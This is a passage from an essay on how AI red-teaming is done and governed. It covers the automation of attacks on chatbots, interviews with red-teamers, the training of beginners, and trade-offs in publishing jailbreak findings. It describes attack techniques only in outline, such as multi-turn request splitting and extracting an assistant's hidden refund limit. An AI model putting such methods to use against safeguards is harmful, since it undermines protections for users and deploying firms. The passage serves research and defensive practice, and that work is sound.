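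The general direction of the forecast is still plausible and fits GPT-Red's results. A course that teaches people to out-argue a chatbot by hand may therefore lose value sooner than one that teaches them to choose goals, direct automated attackers and check the results. But Panfilov and colleagues note that some strategies people discovered, such as spreading a request over several messages, did not emerge naturally from automated methods, and worked on many models once someone had found them. That observation predates GPT-Red, which produces elaborate attacks of its own.

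In their main round of interviews, Ren and colleagues spoke to 15 red-teamers in China. Eleven had high expectations of automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. However, one tester who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system, and could find only a little, had ChatGPT rewrite it in many versions. The whole team adopted the method and, for once, began to lead exercises against a larger group of defenders.

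Automation may also make it harder to train new experts. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that it could limit people's opportunities to build expertise, and argues for tools that support their skill and let them make meaningful decisions. If a scanner does all the simple tests, beginners lose the work that Lave and Wenger would expect them to learn from, and in five years a company may have no one who can tell when the scanner is wrong. The company could keep some simple targets for training, even though software would test them faster, or have beginners investigate the scanner's doubtful results with an experienced colleague.

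### How much to publish

To repeat an attack and check the finding, a second team most needs the prompts, code and full transcripts, which are also what a criminal would most want. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming methods can also be misused, but believe that, on balance, access to the tools helps developers make systems less vulnerable.

This argument is strongest for attacks that are already well known. A criminal gains little from finding an old jailbreak in garak, while thousands of small firms gain a free test they could not have written themselves. The argument is much weaker for a new attack that works on many models and has no fix, because defenders who read about it can do little to stop it. The severity of the harm also matters, since the refund limit could cost a shop some money, while usable instructions for a weapon could get people killed.

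A team that doesn't want to publish everything at once has three main alternatives.

| Approach | What another team can check | What hinders misuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged disclosure: tell the developer first, publish later | Everything, after a delay | The developer has time to fix the fault | Some faults have no fix, and a repaired system can't confirm the finding |
| Restricted archive: give full records only to approved researchers | Everything, if the archive approves them | Somebody checks who is asking and why | Newcomers may find it hard to get in, and records can leak |
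| Method without prompts: publish the strategy, protocol and judge's rule | Whether the approach works when they write their own prompts | Attackers have to write their own prompts too | Software can do more and more of that writing |

Staged disclosure suits the refund case. The tester tells the shop, the shop moves the limit out of the assistant's instructions, and the tester then publishes the conversation with a practice copy of the old assistant that contains an invented limit. Staged disclosure works less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies people already have, even after releasing a safer version.

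A restricted archive is better for dangerous material, because a second team can examine every reply without the material going on the open web. But access rules affect who learns. Gray Swan already runs private arenas for AI developers, where approved participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. Those participants may well gain the most advanced experience available, but there is much they can't tell a beginner. An archive could partly make up for this by admitting students who work with an approved researcher.

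Publishing a method without its prompts gives less protection than it used to. Fang and colleagues built a system that could rebuild attacks from papers alone, though the attacks worked better when the system also had the original code. Withholding code therefore weakens attacks without preventing them, and it hinders honest replicators just as much. Padmakumar and colleagues had their attacker write prompts from a plain description of the goal, without using those stored in garak. As such attackers improve, keeping exact prompts secret will give less protection.

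An organisation that would be embarrassed by a finding can say that publishing it would help criminals, and outsiders can't tell whether that is the real reason. An organisation that withholds findings should therefore at least state what it is withholding and why, and publish the number of attempts, the number of successes and the rule the judge used to score them, which would be of almost no use to an attacker. It can let an outside reviewer see the rest.

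Teachers can avoid most of this problem because beginners don't need a dangerous goal to practise on. Instructors can set up a practice assistant to withhold an invented discount code. Newcomers can then learn to compare replies, log their forecasts and check for made-up answers without producing anything harmful, and the instructor can publish every transcript. These skills may not carry over to the cases where secrecy matters most, so a few newcomers would later have to attack more serious targets under supervision. A test like the hotel trial would show whether the practice had helped.
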